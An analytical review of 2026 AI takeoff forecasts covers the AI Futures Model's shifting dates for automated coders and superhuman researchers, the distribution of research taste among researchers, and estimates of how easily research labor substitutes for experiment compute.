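One of the two causes of the two-year item is that the old model left out diminishing returns to software research, which the modelers hadn't noticed. It implied that if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would permanently improve twice as fast. In the new model, the speedup fades. The median β seems to be 0.315, and at that value a one-time doubling of effort no longer speeds up progress once software efficiency has risen another ninefold.

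The old model also overestimated how much early AI systems would speed up progress. Halfway to a superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, a lab had half of the eventual speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If the progress multiplier rose from 1 to 5 over the whole period, it would have reached 2.2 at the halfway point. Part of the overestimate came from a bug and part from an optimistic choice of formula.

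Every gain in labor sped up software progress in the old model, but in the new one progress also depends on compute for experiments. This delays full automation, because when AI writes code faster, more experiments have to wait for chips.

Slower growth of the workforce and compute has a similar effect throughout. Training compute is a direct input to effective compute, so when it grows more slowly, AI becomes able to do each coding task later and also starts helping with research later.

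The AI Futures Project says these modeling changes shifted its views more than new evidence did. Only 0.6 years of the delay came from measured time horizons falling short of the group's expectations. The December date is therefore better read as a correction to the earlier forecast than as a sign that AI progress had slowed.

### When better taste alone speeds up progress

After AI has replaced the researchers, progress can accelerate in the model through better research taste alone, with no extra chips and no gains in coding. The modelers call this a taste-only singularity. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. With training compute fixed, taste grows as A^m, while ideas get harder to find as A^β. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(m−β), so progress accelerates if

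m > β

and the time for each doubling of the progress multiplier changes by a constant factor:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(β/m − 1)

The median values are about 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. At these values, software has to double about four times before taste doubles once, and ideas become 2.4 times harder to find over those four doublings. Doubled taste only partly offsets this, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. In AI 2027's takeoff model, each doubling took roughly 30% less time than the last.

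With Lifland's settings, progress accelerates through taste alone in 38% of simulations, and 17% are at least as explosive as AI 2027's median. Of the three parameters behind the ratio, how quickly AI taste improves accounts for most of the difference from AI 2027. The new estimate uses data on how quickly AI systems have passed through the human range on various measures, which is better than the old method of working backwards from a guess about how long people alone would need. But progress through the human range at chess or image recognition may not be good evidence of how quickly AI will improve at choosing experiments.

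Takeoff can still be fast if the condition fails, because the lab keeps adding chips and improving its coding. But the process is longer, and the median simulation takes about five years to get from an automated coder to superintelligence. Lifland thinks this is too slow. He raised the chance of it taking less than three years from the model's 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds chips or speeds up the wider economy. He also thinks labs with huge amounts of labor would move to research that needs fewer experiments.

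Most of the modelers' disagreement about takeoff comes from how fast they expect AI's research taste to improve for a given increase in compute. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo expects faster improvement than Lifland does. By August 2026, Kokotajlo had set this parameter to 3 on the model's scale, and Lifland had set it to 2.3.

Kwa's simpler METR model has no separate stage for research taste, so he considers it a model of when AI takes over research, not of what happens next. He accepts that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes research vastly more efficient.

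### How the dates moved in 2026

The December model estimates when the automated coder will arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons to the level at which AI could replace all coders. Nobody knows what that level is, and Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it would take a 100-year horizon. His date moved from 2029 to 2034 if horizons grew exponentially rather than faster than exponentially. Kwa, at METR, suspected that time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the question and preferred direct estimates of how much AI speeds up work.

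By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project explains that new models had continued the fast trend in time horizons. Both forecasters had used a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo reduced to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

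In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates the extra output that AI brings, measured as coding uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median settings were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the extra output, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The extra output then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and puts the automated coder's arrival in spring 2028.

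All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. This agreement is limited evidence, because the same people chose the settings for each method. They admit that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he chose his uplift settings. The five-month estimate also relies partly on two surveys of Anthropic employees, which found an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. The first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is an average.

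The August version assigns a lower probability to very fast takeoffs because it adds the time needed to train a new model with each improved method. The group also clarified that its dates assume nobody deliberately slows AI development. In its updated comparison with AI 2027, the group found that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

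Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, five months ahead of AI 2027. Even Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

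This was so surprising because, under the model's equations, coding labor in the hypothetical lab above would have to grow about 22-fold for research to go 1.7 times as fast without better taste. That is close to the uplift the modelers expect from an automated coder. Either Anthropic nearly had an automated coder in November, or AI was already improving the choice of experiments, or the model underestimates how much coding helps.

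The new dates are for the superhuman AI researcher, and they come from several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growing speed-up for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
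| Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of how much faster they work | mid-2028 |

All the modelers now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

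The February date deserves the least trust. It uses only the few simulations that produced a result very unlikely under the model, so it depends on the most extreme combinations of parameters. It also moves later if the simulations must match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. An observation this unlikely may mean that the equations are wrong, and Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake but reached no firm conclusion. The slower methods don't depend on the model in this way, but they mostly extend trends that are less than two years old.

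Outside commentators disagree about how much the estimate for Anthropic proves. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people are treating a real possibility as the default. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow further acceleration. Outsiders would need that analysis to judge whether experiment compute limits research as much as the AI Futures Model assumes.

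Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasts based on time horizons greatly overestimate AI's ability to do real research. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. This is a serious objection to the December and April dates, which relied on that trend. It bears less directly on the November forecast, which relies mainly on the pace of progress at Anthropic. Naam hardly uses Anthropic's data because the company has published less detail about its internal work.

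## How unequal researchers are, and why it matters for takeoff speed

Takeoff in the AI Futures Model depends heavily on how good AI's research taste becomes. Nobody has yet seen an AI whose research taste is far beyond any person's, so modelers have to guess its value from the differences among people. If the best researcher at a lab gets about four times as much out of each experiment as the median one, they expect an AI that is as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median to get about four times as much as the best.

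A large gap between the best researchers and typical ones points to a fast takeoff. If the best were only slightly better, an AI that surpassed them all would choose only slightly better experiments.

Taste matters so much because experiments use scarce chips. In the hypothetical lab used to illustrate the AI Futures Model, matching the effect of doubling taste would take almost six times as much experiment compute.

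### What researchers told the modelers

Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends for the AI 2027 forecast between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. They had guessed 4 times as fast, and the median answer was 6.25 times. For research taste alone, the median was 3.25, which leaves a factor of about 1.9 for engineering skill.

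They used the answers in two places. To estimate the progress multiplier of a superhuman AI researcher, they needed the gain from replacing a real lab's staff, which already includes some excellent people, with copies of the best. They assumed a real lab is halfway between the all-median and all-best companies on a logarithmic scale, so they took the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5.

For the superintelligent AI researcher, they used 3.25 per median-to-best gap because they expected engineering to be less of a limit by then. This AI is two gaps above the best person, so they raised the multiplier by 3.25 squared, or about 10 times, from 25 to 250.

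Eight friends of the forecasters are a weak sample, and they had to compare two hypothetical companies. One modeler wondered whether people would have given a similar number if asked to compare the tenth-best researcher with the best. If so, the answers reflect how people respond to such questions more than how much researchers differ.

A later survey with 12 responses gives a partial check. The AI Futures Project used it to compare how steeply taste rises from the 90th percentile to the best researcher with how steeply it rises from the median to the best. The ratio of the two slopes was 1.01 if respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind. A ratio of 1 means that every step up the range multiplies taste by the same factor, even near the top. The modeler who reported the result warned readers not to put much weight on it.

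### The distribution of taste

The AI Futures Model assumes that research taste is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the researcher at the 99.9th percentile, roughly the best in a group of 1,000, has a taste of 3.70.

The 99.9th percentile is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by

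3.70^(1/3.09) ≈ 1.53

A researcher one standard deviation above the median is better than 84% of colleagues and has a taste of 1.53. A researcher two standard deviations above is better than 98% and has a taste of 2.33.

The lab's average taste is only about 1.09 times the median, because so few people are near the top. For a lognormal distribution, the average is e^(s²/2) times the median, where s, here 0.42, is the natural logarithm of the factor by which taste rises per standard deviation.

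The bottom of this distribution is less realistic than the top. It gives the worst of 1,000 researchers a taste of 0.27, as far below the median as the best is above it. Judging by salaries, Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the gap below the median was smaller than the gap above it, and suggested this was because labs screen out weaker applicants. They didn't have time to include this in their forecast.

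The ratio of 3.70 also affects whether progress can accelerate through taste alone. The modelers estimate how many standard deviations of taste AI gains for each increase in effective compute, and the ratio determines how much a standard deviation is worth. So m, the rate at which taste improves with effective compute, is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio. Progress would accelerate if m exceeded β, which would require a ratio above about 5.3.

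The table shows how the result changes with the ratio if the other parameters stay at their median values. It leaves out any upper limit on taste.

| Best researcher's taste (median = 1) | Taste of a superintelligent AI researcher (best person = 1) | Length of each doubling of the progress multiplier, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.6 times as long |
| 3.25 | 11 | 1.3 times as long |
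| 3.70 | 14 | 1.2 times as long |
| 5.3 | 28 | the same |
| 10 | 100 | 0.8 times as long |

The eight respondents' answers, 3.25 for taste and 6.25 for overall ability, are on opposite sides of the 5.3 threshold. Only the first measures taste as the model defines it, but people may not fully separate taste from overall ability when they answer. The surveys are much too small to show which side of the threshold the true ratio is on.

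### Averaging people and AI

In the AI Futures Model, while people and AI both choose experiments, a lab's taste is the average across all positions, including those where AI has replaced someone with worse taste. The next table applies this rule to the distribution above. Its last column shows how much the lab's taste would fall if the remaining people left and AI made all the choices.

| AI's taste matches the researcher at the | AI's taste | Lab's average taste | Gain over a lab without AI | Loss if the remaining people left |
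|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.58 | 1.10 | 1% | 47% |
| 25th percentile | 0.75 | 1.13 | 4% | 34% |
| 50th percentile | 1.00 | 1.23 | 12% | 18% |
| 75th percentile | 1.33 | 1.44 | 31% | 7% |
| 90th percentile | 1.72 | 1.76 | 61% | 2% |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.70 | 3.70 | 238% | 0% |

When AI reaches the median researcher's taste, it replaces half of the people who choose experiments, but the gain in taste speeds up research by only 12%. Under Kokotajlo's December settings, serial coding is about ten times as fast by then. In the hypothetical lab, faster coding alone makes research about 2.1 times as fast, and the gain in taste raises this to 2.4. Most of the benefit of taste comes later, when AI goes from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's and the lab's taste triples.

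The last column is harder to believe. When AI reaches the 90th percentile, a tenth of researchers still have better taste than the AI, yet research would slow by only 2% if they left.

Thomas Kwa, who built METR's simpler model, objects to this averaging. Under it, three researchers with a taste of 3.70 in a lab of 1,000 people provide about 1% of the total. Kwa thinks they add more than that because they can set research directions for other people. One of the modelers replied that the group had meant to replace the average with something better but ran out of time. He added that a more faithful version would have to track how much experiment compute each person and each AI controls.

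Suppose the best tenth of researchers in the example choose half of the lab's experiments. The lab's taste without AI is then 1.56 instead of 1.09. If the remaining people left when AI had reached the median researcher's level, research would slow by 39% instead of 18%. If they left when it had reached the 90th percentile, research would slow by 11% instead of 2%. The best people would stay important for longer, but the lab would gain less from an AI that matched its best researcher, about 2.4 times instead of 3.4, because it was already making good use of its best people.

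The square root in the AI 2027 forecast implies that a real lab already benefits much more from its best people than simple averaging would suggest. With the newer model's averaging, the survey answer of 6.25 would have given a gain of about 5.2 instead of 2.5 from raising everyone to the best level, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of 26 for the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier would have roughly doubled.

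The averaging rule affects the pace of research only while people still choose some of the experiments. Once AI passes the best person, the lab's taste is the AI's taste, and the ratio of the best researcher to the median matters much more.

### Beyond the best human researcher

Nobody has data on taste above the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that taste could improve far beyond it, because they see no sharp slowdown in the benefits of skill among the best people and no reason to think humans are near the limits of intelligence. They suggest that AI could eventually be at least 1,000 times better than the best people at choosing experiments. As an intermediate step, they imagine 1,000 or a million Earths and guess that the best researcher among them would have about ten times better taste than the best alive today. They call this reasoning highly speculative.

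The AI Futures Model's distribution gives much smaller numbers. If every Earth had a lab of 1,000 researchers, the best researcher across 1,000 Earths would have about 2.0 times the taste of the best on ours, and the best across a million Earths about 3.4 times. Finding someone with ten times the taste would take more than 100 trillion Earths. Either the true distribution has a fatter tail than a lognormal, or the guess of ten was too high.

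A superintelligent AI researcher in the model is about 9.3 standard deviations above the median, which gives it a taste of about 51 (3.70 cubed). Kwa said he had no idea whether someone that far above the median would find 50 times better research ideas. A modeler replied that the model limits taste at the top, so it rises less steeply than the formula implies, and that the formula is a good approximation near the human range. His evidence for this was the 12-response survey, which can't show what happens above the best person.

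Another reader of the model questioned whether taste is fixed. In his view, people build taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and it goes out of date as the field moves on to new problems. An AI would then need a steady supply of new results to keep its taste current, and each result takes compute. If he is right, AI taste would improve more slowly on a fixed stock of chips than a formula based on effective compute suggests. An AI could still have an advantage, because it could learn from every experiment at the lab, while a person sees only some of them.

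### What pay reveals about quality

Kokotajlo and Lifland also mention salary differences as evidence that researchers vary greatly in ability. A leading lab's most sought-after researchers can earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, though this doesn't necessarily mean they are ten times as good. If they were, the AI Futures Model would be well past the threshold for accelerating through taste alone.

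Anson Ho argues against that inference in Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026). He uses the economist Sherwin Rosen's superstar effect, in which small differences in ability produce large differences in pay. The effect requires that one person's work reach a large market and that several less able people be a poor replacement for one who is slightly better. For example, Usain Bolt won the 100 meters at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and most people don't know who came second.

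Ho thinks AI research meets both conditions. A single improvement to a model can reach almost a billion users. Labs can run only a limited number of large experiments, so adding researchers helps little if they would choose worse experiments.

In his example, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher from two. Hiring a second very good researcher adds little, because both get the same two insights. Suppose each insight is worth $50 million to the lab. The lab could then justify paying up to $50 million more for the superstar, even though the superstar is only 1.5 times as good.

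In that case, running thousands of copies of a top researcher would speed up progress much less than the pay gap suggests. Ho lists other reasons why top researchers might be paid more than their quality justifies. They know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and many of them manage teams. Labs that see themselves as racing for an enormous prize may also pay a great deal for a small improvement in their chances. But he doubts that the argument matters much to people who believe in an intelligence explosion.

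Ho's argument does little to weaken the AI Futures Model, because a ratio of 1.5 between a superstar and a very good researcher fits the model's distribution, in which the best of 1,000 researchers has 1.5 times the taste of one at about the 98th percentile. The argument mainly rules out using pay to justify a ratio of 10 or more. The survey answers are also far below the ratios that pay alone would suggest. But the surveys may not be fully independent of pay, since people who work at a lab have some idea of what its stars earn, and that could affect how good they think the stars are.

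Ho also points out that nobody has a good way to measure a researcher's quality. He adds that a good researcher may need several skills that multiply together, which would produce a lognormal distribution. This would support the shape the model uses but not the value of 3.70.

### Testing AI's research taste

Kwa wrote that someone really needed to run experiments on research taste, and several groups have begun to test AI models' taste directly. *TastyBench* defines taste as the intuitions and judgement that guide open-ended research decisions, and it judges ideas by how quickly the papers gather citations. One version of the write-up is titled *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*.

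A commenter suggested first checking whether a human researcher could score well on the test. Citations depend on fashion and on who wrote the paper, so a low score may not show poor judgement. The commenter proposed giving a model a research problem that people solved only after the model's training ended, such as how to defeat a new security defense. The model's proposal would then be compared with the method that worked. People from other fields who didn't know the answer could take the same test.

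Anthropic compared the judgement of models and experienced researchers on AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, researchers said which ones they preferred, and the models then predicted those preferences. On the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both, researchers agreed with each other 83% of the time. With so few pairs, that figure could easily be off by ten percentage points, so the test can't show whether a model is slightly better or slightly worse than a typical researcher.

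A test of this kind also can't detect taste that is better than the judges'. If a model saw that an unpopular proposal would succeed, it would lose points for disagreeing with the researchers. A discussion of the test, which is called *TASTE*, distinguishes research whose results are easy to check from research whose results aren't. Its author expects developers to build tests for the first kind of research and models to improve quickly on them.

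The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports another comparison, this time directly between AI and human researchers. Judges preferred Claude Opus 4.7's proposed next research step to the human's in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. If these figures were the models' true percentiles among a lab's researchers, they would correspond to gains of about 12% and 18% in the lab's average taste under the AI Futures Model's rule. Noisy judging would push the win rate towards 50%, so Mythos could be further ahead than 60% suggests. But the comparison doesn't measure how much better the winning proposals were, which takeoff models require. The meaning of the win rates also depends on whether the people were typical researchers or among the best at their lab.

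Tests on AI safety research are at an early stage. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?* (August 2026) noticed that it listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorized a paper that came out two months after the model's release. He didn't think this error invalidated the results, but he worried that the test used too few papers and might not have brought out the models' full abilities.

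Outside AI research, models do better at judging ideas after training on records of human judgement. Eleven leading models sorted management research pitches into four levels of quality and chose the right level 31% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing. Panels of journal editors and editorial board members reached 42% by majority vote. Models fine-tuned on years of publication decisions beat all eleven leading models and the experts. In a separate experiment on scientific ideas, a fairly small model trained on human ratings beat the best general models by up to 27% and came close to the level of agreement between independent peer reviewers.

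These models learned which ideas editors and reviewers accept, which is different from learning which experiments will make an AI system better. But AI labs have records of their own past experiments, including unpublished failures. If training on those records worked equally well, AI could gain research taste faster than the AI Futures Model assumes, because that model ties taste to effective compute and has no separate term for such data.

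## Whether compute can replace researchers: estimates from lab records

A lab short of chips for experiments can partly make up for the shortage with better research taste. Whether more researchers or AI workers can do the same depends on σ, which here measures how easily research labor replaces experiment compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimates of this σ from AI lab records and got values above and below 1. They also worked out what each value implies once AI can replace every researcher while the number of chips stays fixed. In the table, γ (gamma) is the weight of experiment compute in research.

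| σ | Progress accelerates if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

The first condition is the familiar r > 1. The second gives part of the weight to compute, so if compute's weight is one half, an r of 1.4 falls to 0.7 and progress slows. The third requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a human team of constant size would already make accelerating progress without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

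### Inferring σ from what labs buy

Whitfill and Wu assume that a lab buys whatever mix of people and chips gives it the research it wants at the lowest cost. When chips become cheaper relative to staff, the lab shifts towards chips, and the size of the shift reveals σ:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

If wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab with σ = 0.5 uses 1.4 times as much compute per employee, and a lab with σ = 2 uses 4 times as much. At σ = 1, compute per employee doubles, and the shares of the lab's spending that go to wages and compute stay the same.

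The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2023. The regressions use 27 yearly observations, although the years listed here add up to only 25. Each lab gets its own constant, so the estimate comes from changes within labs rather than differences between them. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research before 2025.

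| Quantity | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | Researchers are a constant share of all employees |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's data on notable models | No change in years without a major model |
| Research compute | One-third of training compute | A ratio reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024 holds for every lab and year |
| Wages | Financial statements for DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); otherwise job postings, salary websites and news reports | Salary is always 40% of total pay |
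| Price of compute | Rental prices of the chips each lab probably used | Rental prices match the cost of owning chips |

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. The standard error rises to 0.66 when they allow for mistakes in the data, but the estimate is still well above 1. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and labs responded by spending a larger share of their money on it.

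### Why larger frontier experiments reverse the answer

The first regression assumes that a unit of compute is equally useful in any year. But an experiment that taught researchers something about GPT-2 may teach them little about a model trained with thousands of times as much compute. In their second regression, Whitfill and Wu replace research compute with research compute divided by training compute, which is the number of experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models. Each of these experiments becomes more expensive when training compute grows faster than chips get cheaper.

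At a hypothetical lab, staff grows tenfold over some years, while research compute and the largest training run both grow 1,000-fold. Over the same period, the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages.

| | Counting compute | Counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the input per employee | 100 times as much | One-tenth as much |
| Change in its price relative to wages | One-tenth as high | 100 times as high |
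| Implied σ | 2 | 0.5 |

In one column, the lab's purchases look like easy substitution, as if it readily bought a cheap input. In the other, the same purchases look like poor substitution, as if the lab kept spending more to run the same number of experiments because its staff couldn't work without them.

With the real data, the second version gives σ = −0.10. The standard error is 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for mistakes in the data. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the lab could also run more frontier experiments.

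Whitfill and Wu consider the data for the first version better. In favor of the second, they argue that if the first were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change σ. This test is weaker than it sounds because research compute in their data is always one-third of training compute. Any error in training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second regression, which can lower σ even if the first version is right.

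The assumption also holds the number of frontier experiments constant. The second estimate therefore reflects only how staff numbers changed with relative prices at a given level of training compute, and staff numbers hardly changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio varied.

### How much the estimates can bear

The table shows Whitfill and Wu's main results and their checks, with standard errors in brackets.

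| Data or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to predict lab wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

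Whitfill and Wu describe the checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, which is fair for the right-hand column but too generous for the left. With different compute prices, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing 1, and the estimate for the years since 2020 is too uncertain to distinguish from 1. Prices matter this much because if algorithms become twice as efficient, a rented chip does twice as much useful work, so rental prices understate how much cheaper compute for research has become. A larger price drop behind the same shift towards chips implies a smaller σ.

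The estimates in the last row address another problem. If researchers became better at using compute, they would use more of it and also earn more, which would look like substitution in the regression. Whitfill and Wu therefore predict each lab's wages from local pay for skilled workers, which a lab's research methods are unlikely to affect. These predictions work well in the first version but only marginally in the second.

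The estimate of research compute is probably the weakest input. One critic calculated that the method implies about $30 million of research compute at OpenAI, which spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. An error of the same proportion every year would not matter, because each lab's constant would absorb it. But the estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as training, while the regression uses a ratio of one-third. Nobody knows whether either ratio held in earlier years.

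The wage data are nearly as doubtful. Except at DeepMind and in OpenAI's early years, they are estimates for one mid-level grade of researcher. If company shares became a larger part of pay over time, wages rose faster than the data show, and the first version overstates σ. Average pay also rises when a lab hires better people, even if each unit of research labor costs no more.

The method also assumes that researchers' pay equals their marginal product, and Ho's explanations for superstar pay give reason to doubt this. Another critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would speed up its research by a factor of 1.5, while doubling its chips would speed it up by a factor of only 1.18. Such a lab should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute, yet labs seem to spend less on researchers than on compute. If the guess is even roughly right, labs aren't buying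 the cheapest mix, and σ can't be inferred from their purchases.

### A ceiling on the speed of progress

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that a shortage of compute would stop a software intelligence explosion early. Since nobody had a good σ for AI research, they pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson worked out what such values imply in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He gave labor and compute equal weights in a CES function, held compute fixed and let AI labor grow without limit. When σ is below 1, the pace of progress then approaches

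highest pace = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

where today's pace is 1. The next table applies his formula to different amounts of labor.

| σ | Pace with 100 times the labor | Pace with 100,000 times the labor | Highest pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | No limit |

At the manufacturing value, even unlimited superintelligent labor would make progress less than six times as fast, and progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 times implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. From talking to AI researchers, he believes that abundant labor could get much more out of the same chips, largely in the ways that Kokotajlo and Lifland listed for AI 2027's superhuman coder. He therefore expects σ to be between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the ceiling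 has little effect while labor is 10 to 1,000 times its starting level, but it matters once labor has grown 100,000-fold.

The ceiling is also sensitive to the weight on compute, though Forethought treats this weight as less important. At σ = 0.83, raising it from one-half to two-thirds, the figure Ho and Whitfill used, lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6. So someone who accepts Davidson's σ could still expect only a modest speed-up.

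### Small changes and very large ones

Davidson's broader objection is to using CES for this purpose at all. Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, and an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. With equal weights, doubling labor alone raises output by a factor of 1.33 at σ = 0.5 and 1.46 at σ = 2, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. Increasing labor 100-fold raises output by a factor of about 2 at σ = 0.5 and about 30 at σ = 2.

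Whitfill and Wu's data cover a much wider range, but they come from 2014 to 2024, when compute became plentiful relative to people. Takeoff would do the opposite, making AI labor plentiful relative to compute, and no lab has yet operated for long under those conditions.

Past growth in compute and labor provides one test of low values of σ. A critic of the ceiling argument estimated that compute for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in 13 years, and research labor perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If σ had been 0.71 throughout and labs had begun by splitting their research budgets equally between compute and labor, then with a 1,000-fold increase in labor, compute's share should have fallen from 50% to about 1%. Labs in fact spend heavily on compute, which Davidson took as further evidence that σ is above 0.83.

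The test is much weaker if the scarce input is frontier experiments, because training runs grew along with the supply of chips. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen significantly over the past ten years, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against a σ near zero but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because labs also hired many more people in those years, who might have made up part of the shortfall.

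The ceiling on research effort can rise if small experiments are informative enough. Software that is twice as efficient lets a lab run twice as many AI workers and twice as many experiments of a given capability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration returns to λ > β. This no longer holds if only experiments near the size of the largest model are useful, unless the lab stops making its models larger for a while.

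Following the economist Charles Jones, Davidson suggests that σ is low at first because firms need time to reorganize around an abundant input. Factories take years to do this, but fast AI workers might take days or weeks. Estimates based on headcount also leave out the effect of workers thinking faster or better. One critic of the ceiling imagines an OpenAI whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as the real median. If that lab would make progress about ten times more slowly than the real one, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of speed and skill to run out at today's level.

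Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as at least 100,000-fold growth in effective training compute in under a year without new hardware.

### Attempts to settle the question since 2025

Later work has proposed ways to measure σ but has not produced a better estimate. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, described the 2025 findings as inconclusive. They add that nobody knows whether the need for experiment compute rises with the size of training runs, which is the point on which the two regressions differ. Tadepalli cites the same findings as ranging from perfect complements to substitutes.

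The most convincing evidence would come from labs randomly assigning teams different amounts of labor and experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this is expensive and suggest varying AI labor instead of human labor, which would be cheaper and allow changes much larger than twofold. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would help to estimate the weights on labor and compute but would provide little information about σ, because σ has little effect on the result of one doubling.

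### Which takeoff models each value supports

| σ between labor and experiment compute | Evidence for it | Models it fits |
|---|---|---|
| About 0 | Whitfill and Wu's second version | None of the main takeoff models |
| About 0.7 | Manufacturing | Epoch AI's argument for an early stop |
| 0.83 to 1 | Davidson's judgement; the 0.89 in Whitfill and Wu's checks | The AI Futures Model, at 0.87 |
| 1 | Long-run economic growth | Kwa's METR model; Eth and Davidson's estimates for fixed compute |
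| Well above 1 | Whitfill and Wu's first version | The simplest software intelligence explosion models, where only r matters |

The AI Futures Model's value of 0.87 falls between Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates, and neither estimate supports it. Their check with different compute prices gives a result close to 0.87, but one check on a small data set is weak evidence for a central parameter.

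AI 2027 needs an even higher σ for extra labor alone to produce its multipliers. With equal weights, a ceiling of 25 requires a σ of about 0.82, a ceiling of 250 about 0.89 and a ceiling of 2,000 about 0.92. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply to the objection from Amdahl's law that AI can also choose better experiments. Their reply applies here too, because a CES function of labor and compute leaves out that gain. In the AI Futures Model, which counts research taste separately, the ceiling applies only to coding labor.

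A low σ between compute and labor would not support models in which people are a lasting bottleneck, such as Tadepalli's, because σ in those models measures substitution between research tasks. A shortage of experiment compute limits human and AI labor alike, so it would also reduce what an additional human researcher could contribute.

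## What each model implies for hiring and pay
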